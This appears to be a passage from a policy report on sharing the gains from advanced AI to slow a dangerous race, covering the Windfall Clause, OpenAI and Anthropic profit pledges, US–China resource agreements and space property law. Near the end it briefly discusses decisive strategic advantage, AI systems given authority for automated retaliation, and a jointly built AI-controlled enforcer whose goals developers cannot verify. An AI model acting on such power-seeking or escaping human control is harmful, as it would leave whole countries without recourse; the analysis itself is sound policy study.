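Suppose an American permit is worth 100 to a mining company if it can hire ships and sell metal anywhere, but only 40 if the Authority's members refuse to deal with it. A contract with the Authority is worth 60 after royalties, so the company should stay with the Authority if it thinks the chance of a refusal is more than two-thirds. But that assumes the Authority will eventually allow mining. If the company thinks there is only an even chance of that, the contract is worth 30, less than the American permit is worth even if every member refuses to deal with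 the company. Antarctica's governments could delay mining indefinitely because nobody was waiting for income from it. On the seabed, each year without mining rules has made the treaty's share less valuable to the companies that were supposed to wait for it.

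## The Windfall Clause and limits on AI company profits

The seabed treaty never bound the United States, which had the most to gain from mining on its own. The Windfall Clause is a proposal to get AI companies to commit early to sharing their future profits, while none of them expects to pay much. Signatories would donate part of any windfall, meaning profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them.

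### From a principle to a contract

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the common good principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under this principle, people should develop AI far more capable than any human "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom suggested that a company could apply the principle by letting its shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and giving the rest to humanity. Hardly any company expects to earn that much, so the promise would cost almost nothing.

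In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed this suggestion into a possible contract. The donation rate rises in brackets, like income tax, based on the company's profit as a share of world output. The table applies their illustrative rates to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Donation rate | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
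|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The company would donate $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of world output, and only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. The 1 percent rate in that bracket is meant to get a company used to paying before the sums become large. A court could also treat those early payments as evidence that the company intended to be bound.

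The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, which would receive the donations and pass them on. Shareholders might object that the promise violates the directors' duty to act in the company's interest. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow reasonable gifts to charity and use the tax code's limit on deductions, 10 percent of income, as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs, as it would judge stock options. For example, the options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 eventually brought in more than $5 billion, although the whole company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year. No court has tested this argument on a Windfall Clause.

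The expected cost of signing can be small when the payment is unlikely and far off. Suppose a company in 2020 saw a 1 percent chance of owing the $488 billion in 2060. If it discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, the promise would cost it about $108 million. With a 20 percent chance of owing the same sum in five years, the promise would cost about $61 billion. Companies therefore have much less reason to sign once AGI looks close, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project urgent.

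### What a pledge does to the race

The 2020 proposal was mainly about fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether it would also make a race safer, by adding it to the Armstrong model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They use two new quantities. The pledged share, τ (tau), is the fraction of the prize that the winner donates. Donation enmity, here d, measures how far firms' own aims differ from those of the donations. At d = 0 a firm values a donated dollar as much as a dollar of its own profit, and at d = 1 it places no value on the donation at all. A race with enmity e then becomes as dangerous as one with an enmity of

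e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

For example, two rivals with an enmity of 1 consider losing as bad as a disaster. If they pledge half of a prize of 100 and value donations 80 percent as much as their own profit (d = 0.2), the winner keeps 50 and values its donation of 50 at 40, for a total of 90. The loser gets no money but also values the donation at 40, which is 44 percent of the winner's total. Effective enmity therefore falls to 0.56, and the disaster risk falls from 67 percent to 45 percent.

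The clause raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.36 of the prize, even though the winner gives half the prize away. Each firm wins half the time. The winner's AI works a third of the time without the clause and 55 percent of the time with it. Under the clause, an AI that works is worth 0.9 of the prize to the winner and 0.4 to the loser.

The next table keeps the pledge at half and changes only how much the firms value the donations.

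| Value of a donated dollar to both firms | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 1 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 0 cents | 1 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 50 cents | 0.67 | 52% | 0.24 |
| 80 cents | 0.56 | 45% | 0.36 |
| 100 cents | 0.5 | 42% | 0.44 |

If the firms don't care about the donations, the clause is only a tax on the winner. It makes the race no safer, because it halves both what the winner stands to gain and what it would lose in a disaster. The tax does reduce waste, since in the simple contest for 100 each side would spend 12.5 instead of 25.

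The size of the pledge also matters. Under the illustrative brackets, the company that earns $5 trillion donates only a tenth of its profit. That would lower the risk from 67 percent to 64 percent, even if both rivals valued donations at 80 cents on the dollar. Even a company that earned all of the world's output would donate less than half. A clause meant to slow a race would need much higher rates than one meant to fund good causes.

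Firms in the model accept high rates more readily when the race is more dangerous. If they pledge the whole prize, neither gains by winning and both take full precautions. At an enmity of 1, they are better off with that pledge if they value a donated dollar at more than 17 cents. At an enmity of 0.5, where the race is safer even without the pledge, the threshold is 44 cents.

### Why every rival has to sign

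A firm that signs alone gives up profit mostly for its rival's benefit. In the example, the rival would keep the full 100 if it won and would still value the signer's donation at 40 if it lost. The rival would become more careful, but the signer would still get nothing from losing and would have as much reason as before to take risks.

Bova, Müller and Harack therefore propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only when every competitor has signed. Signing first is safe because a firm owes nothing while any rival stays out. But a single holdout, or a company that doesn't exist yet, can stop the whole agreement. If all the leading AI companies had signed in 2020, the agreement would still have lacked Anthropic and xAI, which were founded later.

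### Would a leader stay in?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that firms that sign while evenly matched would rarely want to leave once one of them pulls ahead, because the clause also protects the leader. It makes the second firm less eager to overtake, so the leader can take more precautions and is more likely to survive and collect its prize.

In the example with an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 expects 0.3 of the prize without the clause and 0.49 with it. It would want to leave the clause only if its lead were larger than 0.9, which happens 1 percent of the time. Leaving is more attractive when the race is less dangerous. With the same pledge and an enmity of 0.5, the leader would prefer to leave whenever its lead was larger than 0.45, which happens 30 percent of the time.

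A leader that stays in the agreement may still press for better terms. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.8, a pledge of 24 percent would be enough for it to take full precautions, so it would have good reason to ask for its pledge to be cut in half.

The model assumes that the winner pays, but the winner has less reason to pay once the race is over. Its AI already works, so the donation no longer reduces the risk of disaster. The winner can keep 100, or it can pay and have an outcome it values at 90. If rivals think the winner is only 50 percent likely to pay, the pledge lowers the disaster risk to 58 percent instead of 45 percent.

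### Who would control the money

The model also assumes that the loser values the donations as much as the winner does. Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts this in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. If the winning company's managers choose where the donations go, the clause takes money from a broad group of shareholders and lets a few executives direct it. They couldn't spend it on themselves, but they could give enormous sums to the political and social causes they care about.

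Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company that could make $100 in profit by winning the race. Without a windfall clause, the founder gets $10. If the company pledges half its profits, the founder gets $5 and also directs $50 in donations. The clause makes winning more attractive if the founder values directing a dollar of donations at more than ten cents.

Losing also gets worse if a rival executive will spend the money on causes the loser opposes. In the two-firm example, if the winner values each dollar it donates at 80 cents and the loser values it at 10 cents, the disaster risk is 65 percent, hardly lower than with no clause.

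The usual reply is that the money need not go through the company's managers. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch possible distribution systems that use trusts outside the company's control. Larks answers that no company had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would heavily influence who ran it. The company's own board would probably stop only the worst abuses, since founders often control the votes or fill the board with friends.

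Another suggestion is to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agrees that this would weaken an executive's wish to win, but a shareholder who already gives to charity would value the donations much like an ordinary dividend. The best answer, which Larks also proposes, is for all the companies to name the same recipients in advance, such as every person in equal amounts. The winner would then have no say in who receives the money, and the donations would be worth about as much to the loser as to the winner.

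### Investors and courts

A company that signs the Windfall Clause may find it harder to raise money. An investor who wants 10 percent of a company's future profit can buy a 10 percent stake if the company has made no pledge, but would need a 20 percent stake if it has pledged half its profit. If careful companies are the most likely to sign, the clause could shift investment to careless ones. An assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough companies sign, prevents this among the rivals that sign, but investors could still back a new company outside it.

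O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a company issue new shares whose owners have first claim on windfall profits. This protects new investors by shrinking the pledge. If a company with 100 shares pledges half its profits and later issues 300 exempt shares, the pledge applies to only a quarter of the profits, and donations fall from 50 to 12.5 percent of profits.

Enforcement is even harder. A company that owes a windfall donation would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These steps could help the distributor against a company with better lawyers, but they couldn't help if the company had a decisive strategic advantage.

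### OpenAI's cap and its promise to assist

OpenAI made two promises of this general kind. In 2019 it was a nonprofit that needed investors, so it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. The nonprofit would receive whatever was left after investors reached their limits.

The cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares that can earn unlimited returns. According to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control and received shares worth about $130 billion. Those shares made up about 26 percent of the company.

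The exchange gave the nonprofit more if OpenAI did moderately well and less if it earned a windfall. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI produced $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap and would now receive $130 billion. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and would now receive $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit will also get extra shares if the company's value reaches a certain level, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many (PitchBook, 2026).

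This roughly fits the idea that a promise to limit profits is easier to make when the limit seems unlikely to be reached. OpenAI's profit cap cost investors little in 2019, when few people expected anyone to reach it, and much more once investors thought they might. Investors also had the power to insist on a change. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

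OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

The cap only limited what OpenAI's investors could take if the company won, and gave its rivals nothing. The promise to assist could do more to slow a race, and it requires no payment. In the Armstrong model, the leader could take full precautions if the second team had reliably promised to drop out.

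But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and no rival has a contract that would let it enforce the promise. The 2025 restructuring did not change that, and OpenAI has never invoked the promise. A rival would be unwise to count on it when deciding how much time to spend on safety.

### What the companies have pledged by late 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so investors can hold it to the promises in its public documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation. This means it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty doesn't require it to give away any particular percentage of its profits. The table lists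 the specific commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Commitment | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 | The Foundation owns the shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, about $74 billion | Anthropic has put the shares in a company it wholly owns |
| Additions to the fund | 2% of Anthropic for every 50% rise in its value | Anthropic's board decides each time |
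| Anthropic employees' pledges | About $23 billion in pledged shares, plus matching shares from Anthropic | The program's documents set the match at one or three shares for each one pledged |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of the seven founders' shares, about $112 billion | The founders can withdraw it |

The values come from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and change with Anthropic's share price. The title quotes the description of the founders' pledge in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic says its pledges total roughly 20 percent of its shares, according to AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June.

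Giving shares early is safer for the recipient than promising cash later, because the recipient doesn't have to collect from a company that has already won the AI race. The OpenAI Foundation has this protection, but Anthropic's fund doesn't because the company still controls the shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to charities and direct payments to groups of people. That flexibility may help Anthropic spend the money well, but rivals can't know in advance where the money will go.

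Larks's objection therefore applies to both companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no disclosed shares in the company but sits on its board and the Foundation's, so lowering shareholders' profits would do little to weaken any personal reasons he has for wanting to win. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses three of the seven directors. Shareholders choose another three, and the founders have 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree. The founders therefore have a large say over the company that owns the fund, as well as over their own donations.

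None of these commitments pays a competitor anything, so they can narrow the gap between winning and losing only if the loser values what the winner will do with the money. Suppose two rivals have an enmity of 1 each, and each values a dollar of the other's donations at 50 cents. If both pledged 5 percent, the disaster risk would fall from 67 percent to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if they pledged 20 percent, and to 61 percent if they pledged 26 percent.

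Anthropic's filing also gives little sign that the pledges have made the company less eager to win. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Even a company with generous founders might say this, because it can't donate profits that a rival earns.

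### Public funds that own AI shares

Governments could take a share of AI companies without waiting for the companies to promise one. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI, and President Trump has also spoken in favor of giving the public a stake in AI's growth (O'Brien, 2026). Altman met Sanders in June and said OpenAI was working to make sure everyone could have a meaningful share of the gains.

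O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fund of this kind in 2020. It would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends to the public and give each person a vote they could not sell. Unlike a Windfall Clause, it would start immediately, so companies would be used to it before profits became enormous. It would also be much more expensive. Boards often block buyers who acquire more than 10 or 15 percent of a company, and if the US government seized the shares, it might have to compensate their owners.

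A public fund would divide money much as a tax on the winner would. If it owned half of each company, the winner's private owners would get 50 instead of 100, and the loser's would get only the dividend that everyone receives. Each company would spend half as much on winning in the simple contest, but the disaster risk in the Armstrong model would hardly change.

Rivals could narrow the gap by exchanging shares. If each of two companies gave the other's shareholders 40 percent of its stock, they would create the 60–40 split that lowers the disaster risk to 30 percent in the Armstrong model. Larks lists a similar idea, paying the windfall to the investors in all AGI companies, but thinks it would probably break antitrust law.

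A public fund might affect the race more through its shareholder votes than through its dividends. A fund that owned half of every leading company would gain nothing when one overtook another, and it would lose everything in a disaster. It could therefore vote for all of them to slow down together, although O'Keefe and colleagues warn that antitrust authorities might object to one owner managing several competitors.

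This would work only for companies the fund owned. An American fund would have no shares in Chinese AI companies, and its dividends would go to Americans. It would give the government and voters a direct financial interest in American companies winning, which could make them less willing to slow those companies while China was close behind.

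## A US–China agreement to fix shares of future resources in advance

A public fund in one country would not cover the other country's companies. Only an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover both. In 2026 the two governments set up a new official dialogue on AI. Their announcements on AI dealt with risks, incidents and military use, but not with how the two countries might divide the gains.

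### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese spokesman said the two countries should make AI serve the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides set up the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It wasn't clear what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say the dialogue will cover "risks and benefits", and neither mentions shares of future resources.

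At a third summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its export limits on advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

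Both governments have been more willing to offer AI's benefits to other countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative and that the United States pledged $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, according to Asia Times (2026). These offers may win allies, but they don't guarantee any share of the benefits to whichever of the two powers loses the race.

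### Why a power might give up a chance at everything

Forethought argued in March 2026 that the US and China should agree on shares of future resources while neither knows who would win. In its example, each side controls 10 units of resources today. Without an agreement, one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1.

The example assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase in resources equally. Going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner ends up four tenfold increases above the loser, so an even chance of winning is worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold increases above the loser's share. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

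More generally, a side with probability p of winning values the race at 10^(4p) units. It prefers an even split if that value is below 5,000 units, which is true when p is below about 92%. The same limit applies to its rival, so both sides accept an even split only when each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the stronger side will want more than half.

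| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

In August, Trump said the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). If he privately thought the United States had a 95% chance of total victory, he should turn down an even split but accept a 65–35 split in America's favor.

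The last column also shows why Forethought wants an early agreement. Suppose the American chance is 80% today, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70% or 90%. The amount left to bargain over would then be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of about 7,685, compared with 8,409 now. Waiting might bring the odds closer to even, but on average it reduces the gain. The leader still has some reason to hold out, because its bargaining position may improve. The other side can respond by offering it a somewhat larger share today.

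### How much depends on the attitude to risk

Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption. The next table keeps Forethought's numbers and changes only how much the powers value additional resources.

| How the powers value resources | What an even chance is worth | Chances at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenfold increase counts the same | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| Four times as much is worth twice as much | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
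| Every unit counts the same | 5,000 | Only 50% |

A power in the last row gains nothing from the split itself. A government might value resources this way if it wanted to spread its people or ideology over as much of space as possible, because each additional star would be worth as much to it as the first.

Even that government could have a reason to agree if racing might lead to war or an AI disaster. Suppose the race carries a 20% chance of leaving both sides with nothing, and an agreement would remove that danger. An even chance of winning is then worth only 4,000 units, and both sides accept an even split when each side's chance of winning is between 37.5% and 62.5%. But the agreement provides this benefit only if it stops the dangerous behavior, not if both sides sign and keep racing.

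The two countries may also disagree about their odds of winning. Asia Times reports that Trump claims a large lead, while Chinese state media and commentators have said that Washington fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand. If each side believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would want at least 1,585 of the 10,000 units under logarithmic utility, and an even split would still satisfy both. If they valued every unit equally, each would want at least 8,000, and no division would satisfy both.

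### Why the winner's promise is hard to believe

Political scientists have studied a similar puzzle about war. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because wars are costly, there is nearly always some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

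One reason they might fight anyway is that each can bluff about its strength to get better terms. A second reason is the commitment problem, which is that neither can be sure its rival will keep the bargain later. Suppose everyone knows that one state will have a 95% chance of winning next year. It will then expect 85 from a war, so it will have no reason to leave its rival more than 15. The rival can expect 40 by fighting now. The rising state would promise it 50, but nothing would force it to keep that promise next year.

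Fearon described this problem in three settings: preventive wars, first strikes, and disputes over things that affect future strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism explains all three. In each, power shifts so far and fast that the state about to become stronger can't offer enough now to make up for what it will be able to take later. AGI would be an extreme case because most of the wealth the leader would be promising doesn't exist yet.

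*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops superintelligence. In the usual models, the danger comes from the declining state, because the rising state wants peace so that it can keep growing. However, Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that fought. If the models are right about AI, a generous offer from the leader is weak evidence of good faith, since a leader that planned to break its promise would also want peace while it grew stronger.

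### Ways to hold a winner to its promise

One of several remedies Forethought considers is balanced growth, in which both powers expand at the same pace and retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. Suppose sharing gives each side 50 units a year. A side that cheats gets 70 for one year, after which both race and get 30 a year. Cheating gains 20 once and loses 20 in every later year, so a government that values next year at least half as much as this one gains nothing overall by cheating.

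But if cheating would win 100 a year forever, a patient government has the most to gain by cheating, and the threat to race won't deter it. Like the slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model, balanced growth works only if no single violation can be decisive and each side can see what the other is building. American and Soviet negotiators solved a version of this problem with satellites and inspections, and they limited missile defenses so that each side stayed vulnerable. Advances in AI are harder to track than missiles because a country could make them in secret.

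Another remedy is to start with a smaller agreement and renegotiate it in stages. The first agreement might cover only resources that people could use within 20 years. This makes signing less frightening, and the Antarctic Treaty's provision for a review after 30 years may have helped in the same way. But an expiry date can restart the race. Suppose an agreement evenly splits the first 10 of 100 units of resources, and whichever side is stronger when it expires will get four-fifths of the other 90. The stronger side would get 72 and the weaker one 18, a gap of 54. In the simple contest, each side spends 13.5 trying to become the stronger one, more than half of the 25 it would spend with no agreement.

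A government that expects the agreement to collapse near its expiry date also has less reason to comply with it before then. The negotiators could avoid much of this problem by keeping the old shares in force until both sides accept new ones. The expiry date would then become a review date, but both sides would lose most of their protection against being stuck with a bad agreement.

Automated enforcement would take the decision whether to comply away from the future winner. Each power could give AI systems the authority to retaliate in proportion to any violation, even if its leaders would rather not. It could also install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement. The rival would need to verify that these systems work as claimed, which may be as hard as verifying the agreement itself. Automated retaliation also conflicts with Trump and Xi's reported agreement in Shenzhen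 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

The powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as an AI-controlled military strong enough to defeat whichever side broke the agreement. In the past, such a force would have been a very valuable target for capture, but Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That would be difficult to achieve, because AI developers still can't reliably check what goals their models are pursuing. A mistake would leave both countries at the enforcer's mercy.

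Finally, the two countries could merge some functions until neither could easily act alone, as European states did with trade policy and currency. Forethought mentions Goldstein and Salib's proposal that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. A joint project would remove the race between its members while it lasted, but a member could copy the technology and leave. Forethought is unsure whether any mix of these remedies would work, but is more hopeful than not.

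### Intelsat

Governments have merged strategic technology projects before, though only among friendly countries. The satellite consortium Intelsat began in 1964 as an agreement among the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for an international AGI project.

Members put in capital and paid for the service. In exchange, they received a return on their investment, free access to inventions, and contracts if their companies were competitive. Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

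The allies still had some power, because important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, which required the agreement of at least some European countries. For decisions on budgets, launches and similar matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe alone could only delay those decisions.

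These terms were temporary, and the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and required COMSAT to hand over management. By then Intelsat had launched its first satellite, in 1965, and covered the whole world in time for the 1969 moon landing.

The planned renegotiation did not lead to a damaging race for bargaining power, probably because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. An AGI leader might expect its lead to grow, and would then have no reason to accept such a trade. Satellites also could not give one member the power to dominate the rest. Tying votes to use was harmless when it rewarded telephone calls, but in an AI project it could reward countries for expanding their use of AI before use was measured,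 much as catch records rewarded extra fishing.

Washington also saw Intelsat as a way to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union, which set up a small rival system in 1971. An Intelsat for AGI limited to American allies could similarly share wealth among its members while making China more afraid of losing the AI race. Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing, but expects a small group of allies to be much easier to organize.

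### Sharing technology with a rival that holds back

A leader can also share technology with its rival during the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states whose research brings useful discoveries and sometimes accidents that hurt both. Any discovery might be the breakthrough that ends the race. Under their bargain, the state behind stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

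Whether both states keep the bargain depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, the winner gains 1 in every period after the breakthrough and the loser loses 4. If the leader is two discoveries ahead, both states keep the bargain. If it is only one ahead, the other state prefers to try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader no longer fears its rival enough to share. When the loser loses 1 instead of 4, the leader won't share, however large or small its lead. The larger loss makes cooperation possible in this example because it makes the leader more afraid of a race.

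Paying the rival in cash can fail where sharing technology works. A leader that only pays keeps pulling ahead, and once the rival is too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival expects this, so it would start racing again shortly before that point. The leader would therefore stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the two never make the agreement. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the rival close enough to be a threat. Cash works better in some other cases, and neither method always works.

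Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can sometimes hold even when the leader can't detect hidden research, because a rival that did such research would risk an accident and lose its supply of technology. They compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Alliances are also part of the reason so few have them, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

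The larger difficulty for the United States and China is that the leader in the model keeps the breakthrough for itself at the end, leaving its rival with the full loss. China would in effect be agreeing to lose in exchange for better technology until then. It would probably also want a guaranteed share afterward, and the leader's promise of one would again be hard to believe. American policy also works against such a deal, since the new chip restrictions are meant to withhold technology from China.

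### What a leader could share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that leading AI states could share with other countries: the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and trained people; access to finished AI systems; and money, such as part of company profits or tax revenue. A credible promise to share any of these could reduce the reason to race. They also warn that sharing technology can bring a rival close enough to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

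The form of sharing affects how much the recipient has to trust the giver. A country that receives chips can keep them if relations break down, but it can also use them to compete. Access to an AI system over the internet is much less useful for competing, but the owner can switch it off immediately. Dennis and colleagues note that if a leading state broke its promise, countries that had planned around the benefits could end up more dependent and vulnerable than before. Shares in AI companies fall between the two. They don't help the holder build AI, but the companies' home government could still seize them.

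### Would fixed shares make an autocracy permanent?

Some critics object that an enforceable agreement could do lasting harm, because an agreement that no one could break would also be impossible to correct. If China's government received a fixed share of space's resources and could use it as it liked, a dictator might control enormous numbers of future people forever.

One reply is that without an agreement, an autocracy could still gain the resources by winning the race. If each side is equally likely to win and the winner takes everything, China's average share is half, the same as under an even split. People who most fear a single worldwide dictatorship should prefer the split. Those who think a permanent dictatorship over half the resources is nearly as bad as one over all of them should prefer the race, because it offers some chance of avoiding both.

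The objection grows stronger as the US becomes more likely to win the race. If the US has an 80% chance of winning, China gets a fifth of the resources on average by racing, but half under an even split. An 80–20 split in favor of the US would give China the same average share as racing, and under logarithmic utility China should still greatly prefer that split to a race.

Forethought adds that a future with two systems would at least let people compare them, trade between them and perhaps move from one to the other, whereas a single winner could impose its values on everyone. Even a democratic winner might become an autocracy, because a government with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from voters or foreign rivals.

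The agreement could also set conditions, such as a right to emigrate or a ban on uses that others regard as serious wrongs. It could give some claims directly to individuals instead of governments. Beijing would probably resist such terms, and inspectors would find it much harder to check how a government treats its people than to count its data centers. An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad agreement but could restart the race.

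Other countries could also object that if the US and China divided all future resources between themselves, they would be deciding for everyone else, as the European powers did when they set rules for claiming Africa at a conference with no African states. This objection weakens Forethought's basic case for early agreements, which is that they make the parties better off without hurting anyone else. A country left out would have no reason to respect the division, and if it had advanced AI of its own, it would have a strong reason to race before the two powers could enforce it.

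## Proposals for dividing resources in space

An agreement between the United States and China would matter most for resources in space, because almost all matter and energy are there. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start developing a legal framework for property claims in space before anyone can make large claims.

### How a short lead could become permanent

A country that industrializes first on Earth eventually reaches its neighbors' borders, but in space it could keep growing into places that nobody owns. Suppose two countries each double the number of their automated factories in space every year, and one starts two years before the other. The leader is always four times as large, so the rival can never catch up, even though it grows just as fast and nobody attacks it. By the time the two have used up everything within reach, the leader holds 80 percent of it. With a five-year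 start, it would hold 97 percent.

The same could happen again with other stars. If a settled star system is easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely.

The United States may already have much of the lead it would need to take over the solar system. The cost of launching a kilogram has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The first country to build industry in space would also get the best orbits, have more chances to learn from failure, and be able to build with material already in space. The episode also covers how rivals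 might fight back, for example by jamming satellites or striking launch sites, so even with a lead in rockets, a takeover might not be peaceful.

### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating any part of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. A country cannot gain title by declaring sovereignty or by occupying a place for a long time. More than 110 countries are parties to the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China.

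The Outer Space Treaty does not specify who owns resources extracted in space. The Space Review notes that governments disagree about how to interpret it, and the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on space mining. The American law, from 2015, lets citizens own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, but states that this does not give the United States sovereignty there. The Artemis Accords, nonbinding principles that the United States introduced in 2020, also hold that extraction is not in itself appropriation. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2* counts 76 countries that have signed the accords and 13 that have joined a rival lunar station project led by China and Russia, though only five countries have ever landed on the Moon.

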